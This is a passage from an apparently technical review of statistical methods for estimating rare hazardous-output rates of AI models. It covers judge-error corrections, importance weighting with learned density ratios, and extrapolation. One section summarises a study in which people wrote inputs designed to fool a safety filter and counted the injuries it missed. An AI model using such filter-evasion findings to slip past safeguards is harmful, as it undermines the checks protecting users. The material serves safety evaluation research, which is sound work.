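Three recent papers compare these corrections. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that PPI has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples for any imperfect classifier that does better than chance. PPI++ with the best λ has the lowest variance possible from the same data. Their formulas apply to rare hazards as well, and give the following errors for the example at one in 10,000. Each method uses 10,000 human labels, and the last row uses the two-stage audit described above:

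| Method | Standard error ÷ true hazard rate |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 350% |
| PPI | 320% |
| Human labels only | 100% |
| PPI++ | 96% |
| Two-stage audit: about 1,100 flags and 8,900 unflagged outputs | 35% |

The first four methods use people to label a random sample, which will contain about one hazardous output. PPI does better than Rogan–Gladen, as the theorem implies, but both do much worse than ignoring the classifier. The audit does better because people read the outputs most likely to be hazardous. Its errors are very uneven, though. Its estimate is usually about 9 per 100,000, but roughly one time in twelve the unflagged sample contains a hazardous output and the estimate jumps to about 20 per 100,000.

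In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026, first released in November 2025), Lee, Zeng and colleagues work out when Rogan–Gladen beats counting the same number of human labels, assuming the judge can label unlimited outputs. A judge that is 90 percent accurate on both hazardous and harmless outputs helps only if the true rate is between about 17 and 83 percent. At 99 percent accuracy, the range widens to about 1 to 99 percent. For the classifier in the rare example, the same condition requires a false-positive rate below about 7 in 100,000, which is lower than the hazard rate.

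Even at common rates, current judges may not meet this condition. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two responses, and none met it. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

Chen and colleagues also used Chatbot Arena data, with people's votes as the true labels. They calibrated on a tenth of each set of 414 to 494 comparisons, or 41 to 49 human labels. The 90 percent intervals from Rogan–Gladen had average widths of 0.76 to 0.96, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 to 0.30 for PPI++. The human labels alone would give an interval about 0.23 to 0.26 wide, so the poor judges seem to have neither harmed the PPI++ estimates nor helped them much.

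#### When the calibration set has a different hazard rate

When hazards are rare, a random calibration set may contain none, so an evaluator might build one in which half the outputs are hazardous. Lee and colleagues show that Rogan–Gladen remains valid when the hazard rate differs between calibration and use, as long as s and f stay the same. Ordinary PPI becomes biased because the classifier's average error depends on the mix of hazardous and harmless outputs. Their simulation kept the true rate at 50 percent and varied the calibration rate from 25 to 75 percent.

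This flexibility is harder to use when the hazard rate is one in 10,000, because a 10 percent change in f then doubles the estimate. The calibration set would need millions of harmless outputs that closely resemble the generator's ordinary ones. A judge's error rates can also differ between generators, so a calibration set built for one model may give the wrong correction for another.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting J because Rogan–Gladen becomes unstable when J is small. In one test, the language model Mistral Large judged another model's answers to biology exam questions with a J of only 0.09. The Rogan–Gladen interval for that model's accuracy covered most of the range from 0 to 1, while PPI++ was closer to the true accuracy. A high J is not enough when hazards are rare. The classifier in the example has a J of 0.9, but the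 correction still cannot distinguish a hazard rate of zero from one of 7 in 10,000.

#### Results from common rates

All three papers tested the estimators at common rates. Chen and colleagues simulated rates from 10 to 90 percent with judges that were 60 to 80 percent accurate, and their Chatbot Arena win rates were close to 50 percent. Lee and colleagues used steps of five percentage points, so they tested nothing between 0 and 5 percent. Fiedler studied how accurately models answer exam questions, and correct answers are not rare either.

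The estimators' formulas and the proof that PPI is unbiased remain valid at low rates. The intervals may not be reliable, because they rely on a large-sample approximation that requires enough hazards in the calibration data. If one output in 10,000 is hazardous, a random set of 10,000 outputs has a 37 percent chance of containing no hazards. PPI++ would then set λ to zero and give an estimated hazard rate of zero with no apparent uncertainty, much as the usual plus-or-minus interval does when an ordinary count is zero. Bootstrap intervals have the same weakness, because they come from repeatedly resampling the data, and resampling a set with no hazards never produces one.

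### Injuries in generated stories

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research avoided statistical correction by having people label every output in a large test set. They studied a language model that added one sentence to a short passage of fan fiction, and counted an output as a failure if it introduced or worsened a physical injury. The system kept generating until a separate classifier accepted an output.

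For the test, they collected 100,033 random outputs from the unfiltered model. Two people labelled each output, and a third decided when they disagreed. About 2.4 percent described an injury, 2,447 in all. The researchers then checked which of these each of four versions of the filter would have accepted:

| Training data for the filter | Injuries missed | Estimated failures per 100,000 filtered outputs | 95% interval |
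|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stories | 2 | 3.0 | 0–7.0 |
| With examples people wrote to fool it | 3 | 4.9 | 0–10.0 |
| With automatic paraphrases as well | 2 | 3.4 | 0–8.0 |
| With examples people wrote using software tools as well | 2 | 2.2 | 0–5.6 |

The estimates give more weight to passages for which the filter rejects many continuations. The system retries until the filter accepts an output, so an unweighted share of the accepted test outputs would underrepresent those passages.

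With only two or three misses per filter, the test can't show which version was safest. Ziegler and colleagues say that their bootstrap intervals probably understate the uncertainty, because the sample may have left out a few failures with large weights. A rough check supports this. The first filter accepted about 73,000 test outputs, and an exact interval for two failures in that many is about 0.3 to 10 per 100,000, even without allowing for unequal weights.

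The human labels are another source of error. The researchers examined the four outputs that at least one filter had missed and considered only one clearly injurious. Both of the last filter's misses were ambiguous, so a slightly narrower definition of injury could have reduced its observed failures to zero. Conversely, if the labellers had overlooked an injury in one of every 10,000 accepted outputs, the test would have missed about seven failures, more than it found for any filter.

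The filters also show that a classifier can work well for preventing hazardous outputs but poorly for measuring how often they occur. The first filter rejected about a quarter of harmless outputs, so only about 9 percent of the outputs it rejected described an injury. These mistakes did little harm in use because the system could generate another sentence, and human raters found almost no loss of quality. But the filter's rejection rate would have been a very poor estimate of how often the unfiltered model described injuries.

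### Sensitive conversations in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) contains estimates of rare rates from a deployed product. They describe signs of distress or emotional dependence in conversations, rather than hazardous answers from the model:

| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
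| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The suicide figure for users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs. The categories overlap, so adding the rows would double-count some cases.

OpenAI warns that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can greatly change the results, and that its estimates may change substantially. In a footnote, it explains that detecting a useful share of them means accepting some false positives, just as a highly accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

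OpenAI doesn't say whether it corrected its estimates for classifier errors, and it doesn't report the classifier's sensitivity, its false-positive rate or an interval for the estimates. If the 0.01 percent figure for psychosis and mania is an uncorrected flagged rate, one false alarm per 10,000 messages could account for all of it, even if there were no real cases. With half as many false alarms and a sensitivity of 0.9, the true rate would be about 0.006 percent.

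False alarms can distort rates per user even more, because each user sends many messages. Suppose one flagged message is enough to count a user, and each user sends 30 messages a week. Two false alarms per 100,000 messages would then flag about 0.06 percent of users, almost as many as OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania. OpenAI may use a stricter rule, but the post doesn't describe one.

We can't calculate a hazard rate for ChatGPT's answers from these figures without knowing the share of sensitive conversations in which the model responds badly. OpenAI estimates that an update reduced bad responses in real use by 65 to 80 percent, but does not give the rate before or after. It also reports that 91 percent of the updated model's responses met its standards in a test on suicide and self-harm, but it chose difficult conversations for that test and says the error rates do not represent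 ordinary traffic.

Human review would not settle every case either, since clinicians who rated the model's responses to sensitive conversations agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. Correcting the rate with one clinician's labels could therefore give a noticeably different result from correcting it with another's.

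## Training a classifier to supply the missing density ratio

When the densities in an importance weight are intractable, a ratio classifier can approximate the weight from samples alone. This method requires no control over the generator's noise or intermediate steps, so it suits an evaluator who can only run the generator and read its outputs.

*Training Unbiased Diffusion Models from Biased Dataset* (Kim, Na and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2010 paper by Gutmann and Hyvärinen for the technique, which is also known as noise-contrastive estimation. Gutmann and Hyvärinen used it to learn the density of a dataset. They trained a classifier to distinguish the data from artificial noise with a known density, then multiplied the learned ratio by the noise density to get the density of the data. Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan list earlier related work by Qin (1998) on case-control studies, which compare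 people who have a disease with people who do not.

GANs, introduced in 2014, use such a classifier to train a generator. The classifier is trained to tell generated images from real ones, and the generator is trained to make the classifier fail. In *Generative Adversarial Nets from a Density Ratio Estimation Perspective* (2016), Uehara, Sato and colleagues pointed out that the best classifier for a fixed generator outputs p/(p + q), where p is the density of the real images and q that of the generated ones, so training the classifier amounts to estimating a density ratio. In the same year, Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan listed classifiers as one of four general ways to compare an implicit model with data. However, the classifier left over from training a GAN is of little use to an evaluator, because it compares the generator with real images rather than with a second generator, and it is always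 slightly out of date because the generator keeps changing.

### From a score to a hazard rate

Let p be the density of the target, the generator under test. Let q be the density of a reference generator that produces hazards often and serves as the proposal. The evaluator draws n_p outputs from the target and n_q from the reference, and trains a classifier to give the probability D(x) that an output x came from the target. In the combined sample, outputs like x come from the two generators in the proportions n_p p(x) to n_q q(x). The best possible classifier therefore gives

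D(x) = n_p p(x) / [n_p p(x) + n_q q(x)].

Dividing this by 1 − D(x) cancels the denominator, and rearranging gives the importance weight:

w(x) = p(x)/q(x) = (n_q/n_p) × D(x)/(1 − D(x)).

When the two samples are the same size, the correction n_q/n_p is 1. With 10,000 outputs from the target and 100,000 from the reference, it is 10. A score of 0.5 then means that x is ten times as probable under the target, because x is equally likely to have come from either sample even though the target's sample is a tenth the size.

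To estimate the hazard rate, the evaluator draws n new outputs from the reference, labels them, and averages the label times the learned weight. The result can also be written as

π = (hazard rate of the reference) × (average weight of the reference's hazardous outputs).

Suppose 10 percent of the reference's outputs are hazardous and the target's rate is one in a million. Their average weight must then be 10⁻⁵, which corresponds to a classifier score of about one in 100,000 if the classifier is trained on equal numbers of samples from the target and the reference. If the classifier gives them a score of one in 1,000 instead, the estimate will be about 100 times too high, even though either score means that the output almost certainly came from the reference.

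### Training and calibration

The usual recipe has four steps:

1. Draw outputs from both generators with the same prompts and sampling settings, and set some aside. If the prompts differ, the classifier may learn to recognise the prompts.
2. Train a network to minimise the log loss, which is −log D(x) for an output from the target and −log(1 − D(x)) for one from the reference. The true probability gives the lowest average loss.
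3. Check the scores on the outputs set aside.
4. Convert the scores into weights for new reference outputs. The classifier is likely to be overconfident about outputs it trained on.

The check in the third step tests whether the classifier's scores are calibrated. Among outputs with a score near 0.7, about 70 percent should come from the target. If the scores are poorly calibrated, *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision* (Choi, Grover and colleagues, 2020) suggests a standard correction such as Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from the scores to the observed frequencies.

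Choi and colleagues call calibration a necessary but insufficient check. A classifier that scores every output 0.5 is perfectly calibrated on equal numbers of samples from the model and the reference, but it gives every output a weight of 1, so the estimated hazard rate is the reference's rate.

Calibration is also hard to test at the scores that matter here. Grover, Song and colleagues (2019) found in *Bias Correction of Learned Generative Models using Likelihood-Free Importance Weighting* that their classifiers were well calibrated without adjustment, using ten bins of scores. If the bins have equal width, the lowest runs from 0 to 0.1 and mixes scores of one in 100 with scores of one in 100,000. Checking a score of one in 100,000 to within 10 percent would take about ten million held-out outputs that all receive that score.

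Another simple check is whether the weights average 1 over all the reference's outputs, as they should because the densities p(x) add up to 1. Hazardous outputs with weights near 10⁻⁵ contribute almost nothing to that average, so the average can be correct even when their weights are wrong by a factor of 100.

### Adjusting the weights

Learned weights can vary enormously, and Grover and colleagues consider three adjustments that reduce the variance or limit extreme values. Each can add bias, and for a rare hazard the bias can be much larger than the rate being estimated.

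Self-normalisation divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n. This cancels any constant factor by which all the weights are wrong. It also adds a bias of roughly

(1/n) × [π × (average of w²) − (average of w²h)],

where both averages are over the reference's outputs. The bias vanishes as n grows, but n may have to be huge. In the earlier example of a normal distribution shifted to 4.75, self-normalising the exact weights of the 540 samples would typically give an answer more than ten times too high. The sum of the weights depends on harmless outputs that the shifted distribution rarely produces, so it usually comes out far too small.

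Flattening raises each weight to a power α between 0 and 1. At α = 0 every weight is 1, and the estimate equals the reference's hazard rate. At α = 0.5 a weight of 10⁻⁵ becomes about 0.003, which makes the estimate roughly 300 times too high.

Clipping usually caps large weights, which lowers the estimate by removing part of the weight from hazards that the target produces more often than the reference does. Grover and colleagues instead set a floor under small weights. If 10 percent of the reference's outputs are hazardous, even a floor of 0.001 keeps the estimate from falling below one in 10,000.

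### Likelihood-free importance weighting

Grover and colleagues wanted to correct a generative model's flaws rather than measure its hazards. They drew outputs from a trained model and weighted each one by the learned ratio, with the distribution of real data as the target.

The first tests used two generators of small images, PixelCNN++ and a GAN called SNGAN. Weighting removed 23.35 percent of the bias for PixelCNN++ and 13.48 percent for SNGAN, averaged over three common measures of image quality. On one of these measures, where lower is better, PixelCNN++ improved from 58.7 to 55.8, while real images scored 5.2. Weighted synthetic images also raised a handwritten-character recognition program's accuracy from 66.03 to 68.18 percent.

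In a further test, they estimated how well a control policy would perform on three simulated robots, using runs from a learned model of each robot's movements. A classifier compared real and simulated steps to estimate a density ratio for each step, and they weighted each run by the product of its steps' ratios. Weighting cut the root-mean-square error by 50.25 percent. For one robot, a swimmer, the true return was 36.7, the unweighted estimate was 100.4 and the weighted estimate was 25.7.

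Grover and colleagues also compared the adjustments directly by estimating the averages of 2,048 image features from 10,000 generated images. The table gives the mean squared error of some of the versions they tried:

| Weights | PixelCNN++ | SNGAN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0116 | 0.0026 |
| Learned, without adjustment | 0.0257 | 0.0015 |
| Self-normalised | 0.0046 | 0.0016 |
| Flattened with α = 0.25 | 0.0175 | 0.0011 |
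| Floor of 1 | 0.0340 | 0.0170 |

For PixelCNN++, the unadjusted weights more than doubled the error compared with using no weights. Self-normalisation helped both models, and Grover and colleagues found that it worked best in their applications. However, they were estimating averages to which most outputs contribute, so the result does not apply to estimating the frequency of a hazard that most outputs lack.

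### Generators that are too easy to tell apart

A classifier can correctly identify the source of nearly every output and still estimate the density ratio very poorly. Suppose the target's outputs follow a normal distribution centred at 0 and the reference's follow one centred at 10, both with standard deviation 1. The best classifier puts the boundary at 5 and errs about three times in ten million. If the evaluator draws 10,000 outputs from each generator, there is a 99.4 percent chance that none falls on the wrong side of the boundary.

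At the centre of the reference's distribution, the true density ratio is e^(−50), or about 2 × 10⁻²². If the centres were 12 apart instead of 10, it would be e^(−72), several billion times smaller. A classifier could separate the samples perfectly in both cases, and the log loss would then keep falling as the scores became more extreme, so the size of the learned ratio depends largely on when training stops.

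Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, named this the density-chasm problem. They demonstrated it with a very narrow normal distribution and a wide one. Their model had the correct form and one unknown parameter, and they tried every value on a fine grid, so neither the model nor the optimisation could have caused the error. With 10,000 samples, the best-fitting value was still far from the true one. Over the range they tested, the error fell only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially.

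In a similar example, *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (2022) shows that the loss becomes flatter around its minimum as the two distributions move apart, so very different ratios fit the sample almost equally well.

Rhodes and colleagues found that classifiers usually work when the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions is below about 20 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). The two normals above are 50 nats apart. For text, the divergence adds up over tokens, so two language models that differ by an average of 0.1 nats per token are 20 nats apart after 200 tokens.

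Generated images can be just as easy to tell from real ones. Grover and colleagues note that generated images often contain small artefacts that let a classifier make very confident predictions. In *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio*, Xu, Wei and Ma (2025) compared 160,000 realistic faces from a diffusion model with real photographs. Their network scored 159,719 of the generated faces as less like real data than any of the photographs. The network had trained on the images it scored, so memorisation may explain part of this separation.

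### Hazards missing from the target's sample

Even if the two generators overlap well, the target's sample may contain no hazardous outputs. If the evaluator draws 100,000 outputs from each generator, with the hazard rates used above (10 percent for the reference and one in a million for the target), the classifier's training data will include about 10,000 hazardous outputs from the reference and, nine times in ten, none from the target. The target's sample would probably also contain none if its hazard rate were one in ten million.

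A simple classifier shows how little the reference adds here. Suppose it sees only whether an output is hazardous, and that k_p of the target's outputs and k_q of the reference's are. The learned weight of a hazardous output is then (n_q/n_p) × (k_p/k_q). Multiplying this by the reference's observed hazard rate, k_q/n_q, gives

estimated π = k_p/n_p,

which is the ordinary count. The reference's outputs contain no information about how often the target fails, so any improvement on counting has to come from an assumption about the shape of the ratio.

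Assuming the correct form for the density ratio can greatly reduce the number of outputs needed. In the earlier example, the target is centred at 0, the reference is centred at 4.75, and an output is hazardous when x exceeds 4.75. The logarithm of the density ratio is then a straight line in x. If the evaluator fits a classifier of this form, the large-sample formula for its error implies that about 200,000 outputs from each generator are enough to estimate the rate of one in a million to within 10 percent, whereas counting hazardous outputs would take 98 million. The classifier learns the slope of the line where the two samples overlap and extends it into the hazardous region, where the target sample probably contains no outputs.

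But we cannot confirm from the sample that the line continues. Suppose that one target output in 100,000 follows the reference's distribution instead, perhaps because an unusual prompt switches off the model's safety training. The true hazard rate is then six in a million, but the training sample will contain about two outputs that follow the reference's distribution. They will raise the estimate by only about 2 percent, leaving it close to one in a million.

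With a neural network, the evaluator makes the assumption implicitly. Xu and colleagues note that common networks extrapolate in straight lines beyond their training data, and they found large errors in that region even for one-dimensional normal distributions.

The method may be more useful for reducing labelling than for reducing sampling. Training the classifier requires only a record of which generator produced each output, which the evaluator already has. If the target's hazard rate is one in 10,000, a million unlabelled outputs will contain about 100 hazards for learning the ratio. People then need to label only a modest sample from the reference, where hazards are common. The ratio near the hazards is still learned from about 100 examples, so the relative error will be at least about 10 percent.

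### Ratios of features

Evaluators often train the classifier on features of an output, such as its topic or an embedding (a list of numbers in which a network summarises a text or image). This makes the generators harder to separate, but it changes what the classifier learns. If f(x) stands for the features of x, even a perfect classifier now gives

w_f = (density of f under the target)/(density of f under the reference).

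A classifier that sees only certain features of an output estimates the average true weight over all the reference's outputs that share those features. If a hazardous output and a harmless one have the same features, the classifier must give them the same weight.

Suppose the only feature is whether an answer concerns chemistry. Chemistry makes up 20 percent of the reference's answers and 50 percent of the target's, so the classifier learns a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for chemistry and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for everything else. In the reference, one answer in 10,000 is hazardous, whatever the topic. The target is 100 times worse, with one hazardous answer in 100. The estimate for the target is

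0.2 × 0.0001 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.0001 × 0.625 = 0.0001,

which is the reference's own rate and 100 times too low.

The same happens for any features that are independent of the hazard under the reference. The average of a product is then the product of the averages:

average of (h × w_f) = (average of h) × (average of w_f) = (hazard rate of the reference) × 1.

The result does not depend on the target's hazard rate. If the target were 100 times safer than the reference, the estimate would be 100 times too high, so ranking the two generators by this method could hide a real difference between them. More training data would not help, and the classifier would pass both the calibration check and the check that the weights average 1.

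When the features do predict the hazard, the estimate is

sum over f of (share of the target's outputs with features f) × (share of the reference's outputs with features f that are hazardous).

Epidemiologists do the same when they apply one country's death rates by age to another country's population. The answer is right if people of the same age die at the same rate in both countries. Choi and colleagues reweight a biased set of face photographs using a smaller, more representative one. A theorem about their method similarly assumes that the two sets differ in the proportions of each subgroup but not in what the photographs within a subgroup look like. That is reasonable for photographs of people, but an evaluator cannot assume that two generators are equally hazardous on each topic, because the purpose of the test is to measure how hazardous they are.

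*Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) points out that a reversible transformation of the data leaves the density ratio unchanged. An embedding usually discards information, so it may change the ratio. Xu and colleagues found that comparing faces by low-dimensional features smoothed out the differences and made the results depend heavily on the choice of features. They used the raw pixels instead, and their network could then separate almost all the generated faces from the real ones.

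Adding the hazard label to the features removes this bias in principle, because the classifier can then give hazardous outputs their own weight. But it must still learn that weight from the hazardous outputs in the target's sample, which may contain none if the hazard is rare.

### Telescoping through intermediate distributions

Rhodes and colleagues respond to the density chasm by dividing it into smaller gaps. They create a chain of intermediate distributions m₁, m₂, …, m_K between p and q, train a classifier for each neighbouring pair, and multiply the results:

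p/q = (p/m₁) × (m₁/m₂) × … × (m_K/q).

All the intermediate densities cancel, so nobody has to know them. The classifiers need only samples, which Rhodes and colleagues make by mixing pairs of outputs. For continuous data, they take a weighted sum of an output x₀ from the target and an output x₁ from the reference,

√(1 − α²) × x₀ + α × x₁,

with α increasing from 0 to 1 along the chain. For discrete data, they replace one part of the first output after another with the corresponding part of the second.

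For the two normals ten standard deviations apart, nine intermediate distributions divide the gap into ten steps of one standard deviation. The best classifier for telling neighboring distributions apart is wrong 31 percent of the time, so even a modest sample contains plenty of information about their ratio.

In a test with a narrow and a wide normal distribution, telescoping was more accurate with 100 samples than a single classifier was with 100,000. In a test with 320-dimensional normal distributions, it remained accurate at 80 nats, but single classifiers became severely inaccurate above 20 nats. Telescoping also helped a model of handwritten digits produce better samples and assign a higher probability to real digits.

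The weakness is that each classifier has to score outputs unlike those it was trained on. In the example of two normals, the classifier for the first step trains on samples centred at 0 and 1, but to estimate a hazard rate, the evaluator must apply it to hazardous outputs from the reference, which lie near 10. A classifier with the correct straight-line form will extrapolate correctly, but a flexible network may not. Rhodes and colleagues did not find this mismatch to be a problem in their experiments, and they suggest that sharing most of the network between steps may help, but they say the mismatch needs more analysis.

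Telescoping therefore addresses separability but not the other two failures. The step nearest the target still depends on a sample that contains almost no hazards. If all the classifiers use the same features, the intermediate feature densities cancel, and the product is again the ratio of feature densities, with the same bias. Telescoping is also harder with text, because replacing half of one answer with half of another produces an obvious break. A classifier could probably detect it easily, which would make even neighbouring distributions separable.

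Other researchers have changed the classifier or its training. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* uses multinomial logistic regression, in which one classifier chooses among several distributions at once. It also describes a 2021 proposal that keeps a single two-way classifier but replaces the log loss with an exponential one and uses a different form of gradient descent. Better optimisation helps when training stalls on the flat part of the loss, but the error in Rhodes and colleagues' demonstration arose because the sample lacked information, which better optimisation can't supply.

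#### Adding noise

Kim and colleagues bring the two distributions closer by adding noise to the outputs, as a diffusion model does during training. In a two-dimensional example, their classifier was overconfident on clean data and became more accurate as the noise increased. Its average error over all noise levels was 39.1 percent of its error on clean data.

They needed ratios at every noise level because they were using them to train a diffusion model. An evaluator needs the ratio for the clean output. Noise removes information, as a coarse set of features does. With enough noise, the two generators become indistinguishable, every weight is 1, and the estimate is again the reference's hazard rate.

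### The relative density ratio

The ordinary density ratio has no upper limit, which makes it difficult for a network to learn. Xu and colleagues replace it with the relative density ratio, which compares the target with an equal mixture of both generators:

relative ratio = p(x) / [½p(x) + ½q(x)] = 2w(x)/(w(x) + 1).

This always lies between 0 and 2. It is twice the score of a perfect classifier trained on equal numbers of samples from the two distributions, so it contains the same information as the ordinary ratio. Uehara and colleagues used a similar mixture in 2016 to stop the training of some GANs from breaking down.

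To estimate a hazard rate, the evaluator would draw half the outputs from each generator, multiply each output's hazard label by its relative ratio, and average the results. This is a defensive mixture with a learned weight instead of an exact one.

Xu and colleagues train their network on a loss derived from the Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, instead of the usual log loss. The squared distance between the target and the mixture runs from 0 when the two generators are identical to about 0.293 when they have no overlap. They first tested the method on 1,000 samples from each of two normal distributions. When the centres were eight standard deviations apart, the relative ratio correctly gave almost exactly the maximum distance, while the estimate from the ordinary ratio was far too low.

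They then compared real data with the outputs of several generators:

- On handwritten digits, a variational autoencoder had a squared distance of 0.277 and a GAN 0.135. The GAN produced too few ones and sixes.
- On faces, the diffusion model rarely produced strong shadows and concentrated on evenly lit portraits.
- On data about gut bacteria, a generator that looked good on standard plots placed most of its samples in a region with few real ones.

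These results show that the method can find differences that people would miss, but not how accurate the individual ratios are, because nobody knows the true ratios for such data. Xu and colleagues tested accuracy separately on simulated mixtures of normal distributions, with 1,000 training samples from each distribution. Their network had a mean squared error of 0.06 in two dimensions and 0.19 in 100 dimensions, compared with 0.20 and 0.30 for the classifier method. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because it used a four-layer neural network while the classifier was a simple logistic regression. The improvement may come from the network rather than from the relative ratio or the new loss.

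For rare hazards, both methods are far too imprecise. A mean squared error of 0.06 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 2. With hazard rates of 10 percent in the reference and one in a million in the target, the relative ratio of a hazardous output should average about 0.00002. Suppose the network overestimates it by just 0.01. About 5 percent of the mixture is hazardous, so the estimate rises by

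0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005,

which is 500 times the true rate. The upper bound of 2 prevents a few enormous weights from dominating the estimate, but here the difficulty is to tell one very small weight from another. The relative ratio also does nothing about features that omit the hazard.

The main experiments of Grover, Rhodes, Xu and their colleagues do not estimate a hazard rate, so they provide no evidence that learned ratios work for rates below one in 10,000. Researchers could test this with two ordinary language models, whose token probabilities give the exact density ratio. They would train the classifier on the models' texts alone, then compare its estimated ratios for hazardous outputs with the exact ones. This comparison would reveal a 100-fold error even if the classifier had passed every calibration check.

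## Extrapolating to rates too low to observe

An evaluator can use extrapolation to estimate a hazard rate even when the generator under test has produced no hazardous outputs. The evaluator measures something related but more common, such as the failures of a less safe model, fits a trend to the measurements and extends it to the rate that is too low to observe. Engineers extrapolate in the same way when they use a few decades of tide records to set the height of a sea wall. The estimate's accuracy depends on whether the trend continues beyond the data.

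### Extrapolating from a model's activations

In 2024, Wu and Hilton tested this idea on the task later used for GA-AMLS, estimating how often a particular token is a very small language model's most likely output on random inputs. For each of eight input distributions, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to obtain reference rates, then chose up to 256 target tokens with rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The lowest reference rates are based on only about four occurrences. Each estimator could run the model only about 65,000 times, so counting would almost always have returned zero.

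The main extrapolation method in "Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" was quadratic logit decomposition (QLD). QLD records the model's activations just before the output for about 65,000 inputs. It splits each record into a part along a direction that strongly affects the target token and a part containing everything else. It then pairs every first part with every second part, creating about 4.3 billion artificial records, and counts how many would produce the target token.

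Suppose the event requires both parts to be unusually large, and each is large enough once in 1,000 inputs. If the parts are independent, the event's probability is one in a million. A sample of 10,000 inputs will probably not contain it, but about ten records will have a large first part and ten a large second part. Pairing every first part with every second part gives 100 events among 100 million combinations, which is the correct rate. If a large first part made a large second part ten times as likely, the true rate would be ten in a million, and the sample would probably not reveal the dependence.

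Wu and Hilton compared QLD with a simpler extrapolation and with two importance sampling methods that search for inputs likely to produce the token. The table shows the average Itakura–Saito loss, where lower is better:

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single guess for all tokens | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal curve fitted to the target token's shortfall | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
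| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, changing input tokens separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, changing input tokens jointly | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The single guess is used in place of counting. Both importance sampling methods beat QLD on average at every model size, and QLD's advantage over the single guess was smaller for the two larger models. Giving QLD many more samples improved it, but its performance leveled off while still worse than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton conclude that the independence assumption was limiting it.

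#### The case for using internals

Wu and Hilton still prefer to pursue estimates based on a model's internals, because importance sampling has to find an input that causes the hazard, which may be impossible in practice. They give the example of a model that outputs a 256-bit code, the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, but it is easy to estimate the code's probability by treating the bits as random.

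Researchers also want to use the estimates in training. Lowering an importance sampling estimate means finding bad inputs and training on them, which developers already do in adversarial training. An estimate based on activations could let developers reduce failures for which nobody has found an example.

Complexity theory gives a reason to doubt that such estimates can always succeed. A neural network can encode any logical puzzle so that the hazard occurs only if the input solves the puzzle. An estimator that was always accurate to within a factor of ten could distinguish a rate of zero from a tiny positive one, and so could determine whether the puzzle has a solution. Computer scientists believe no efficient method can do this for every puzzle.

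The hash example is a partial reply, because it shows that a sensible estimate can be easy even when the search is hard. But the estimate rests on the unproven assumption that the bits behave randomly. Whether trained language models allow similar shortcuts for realistic hazards is an open question.

### Forecasting the most dangerous prompt

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates over prompts instead of activations. A developer might test 1,000 prompts before releasing a model that then receives millions. Even if none of the 1,000 produces a hazard, some will come closer to producing one than others, and the method uses the closest to forecast how dangerous the worst of the later prompts will be.

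Let q be the probability that a given prompt leads to a hazardous output. The method converts each q into a score,

ψ = −log(−log q),

using natural logarithms. The score is −2.9 when q is 10⁻⁸, −0.8 when q is 0.1 and 2.3 when q is 0.9. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics behind the sea wall calculation, shows that the highest of many independent values tends to follow one of three standard distributions under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores lead to the one called the Gumbel distribution. The upper tail then follows a straight line:

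log(share of prompts with a score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

where a is negative. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of n prompts, they set the share to 1/n, solve for the score and convert it back:

ψₙ = −(log n + b)/a, and qₙ = exp(−exp(−ψₙ)).

Suppose the fitted line gives q = 10⁻⁸ for the top prompt in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for the top prompt in 1,000. The exponent has halved, and the line implies that it will halve again with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts:

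| Number of prompts | Probability of a hazard from the worst prompt | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ | Test |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | Test |
| 10,000 | 1% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 32% | Forecast |

Even if the Gumbel assumption is right, ten points determine the slope of such a line only to within about a third. An error of that size could move a 10 percent forecast for 100,000 prompts to anywhere between about 3 and 23 percent. Whatever the data, the forecast also keeps rising towards 100 percent as the number of prompts grows. If the model's worst possible prompt had only a 1 percent chance of producing a hazard, the forecast would eventually be far too high.

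From the same fit, Jones and colleagues forecast the share of prompts for which q exceeds a threshold. They also forecast the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one hazard if the model answers each of n prompts once:

1 − (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × … × (1 − qₙ).

The aggregate risk can be high even when no single prompt is very dangerous. If each of 10,000 prompts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a hazard, the chance of at least one hazard is 63 percent.

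#### Measured errors

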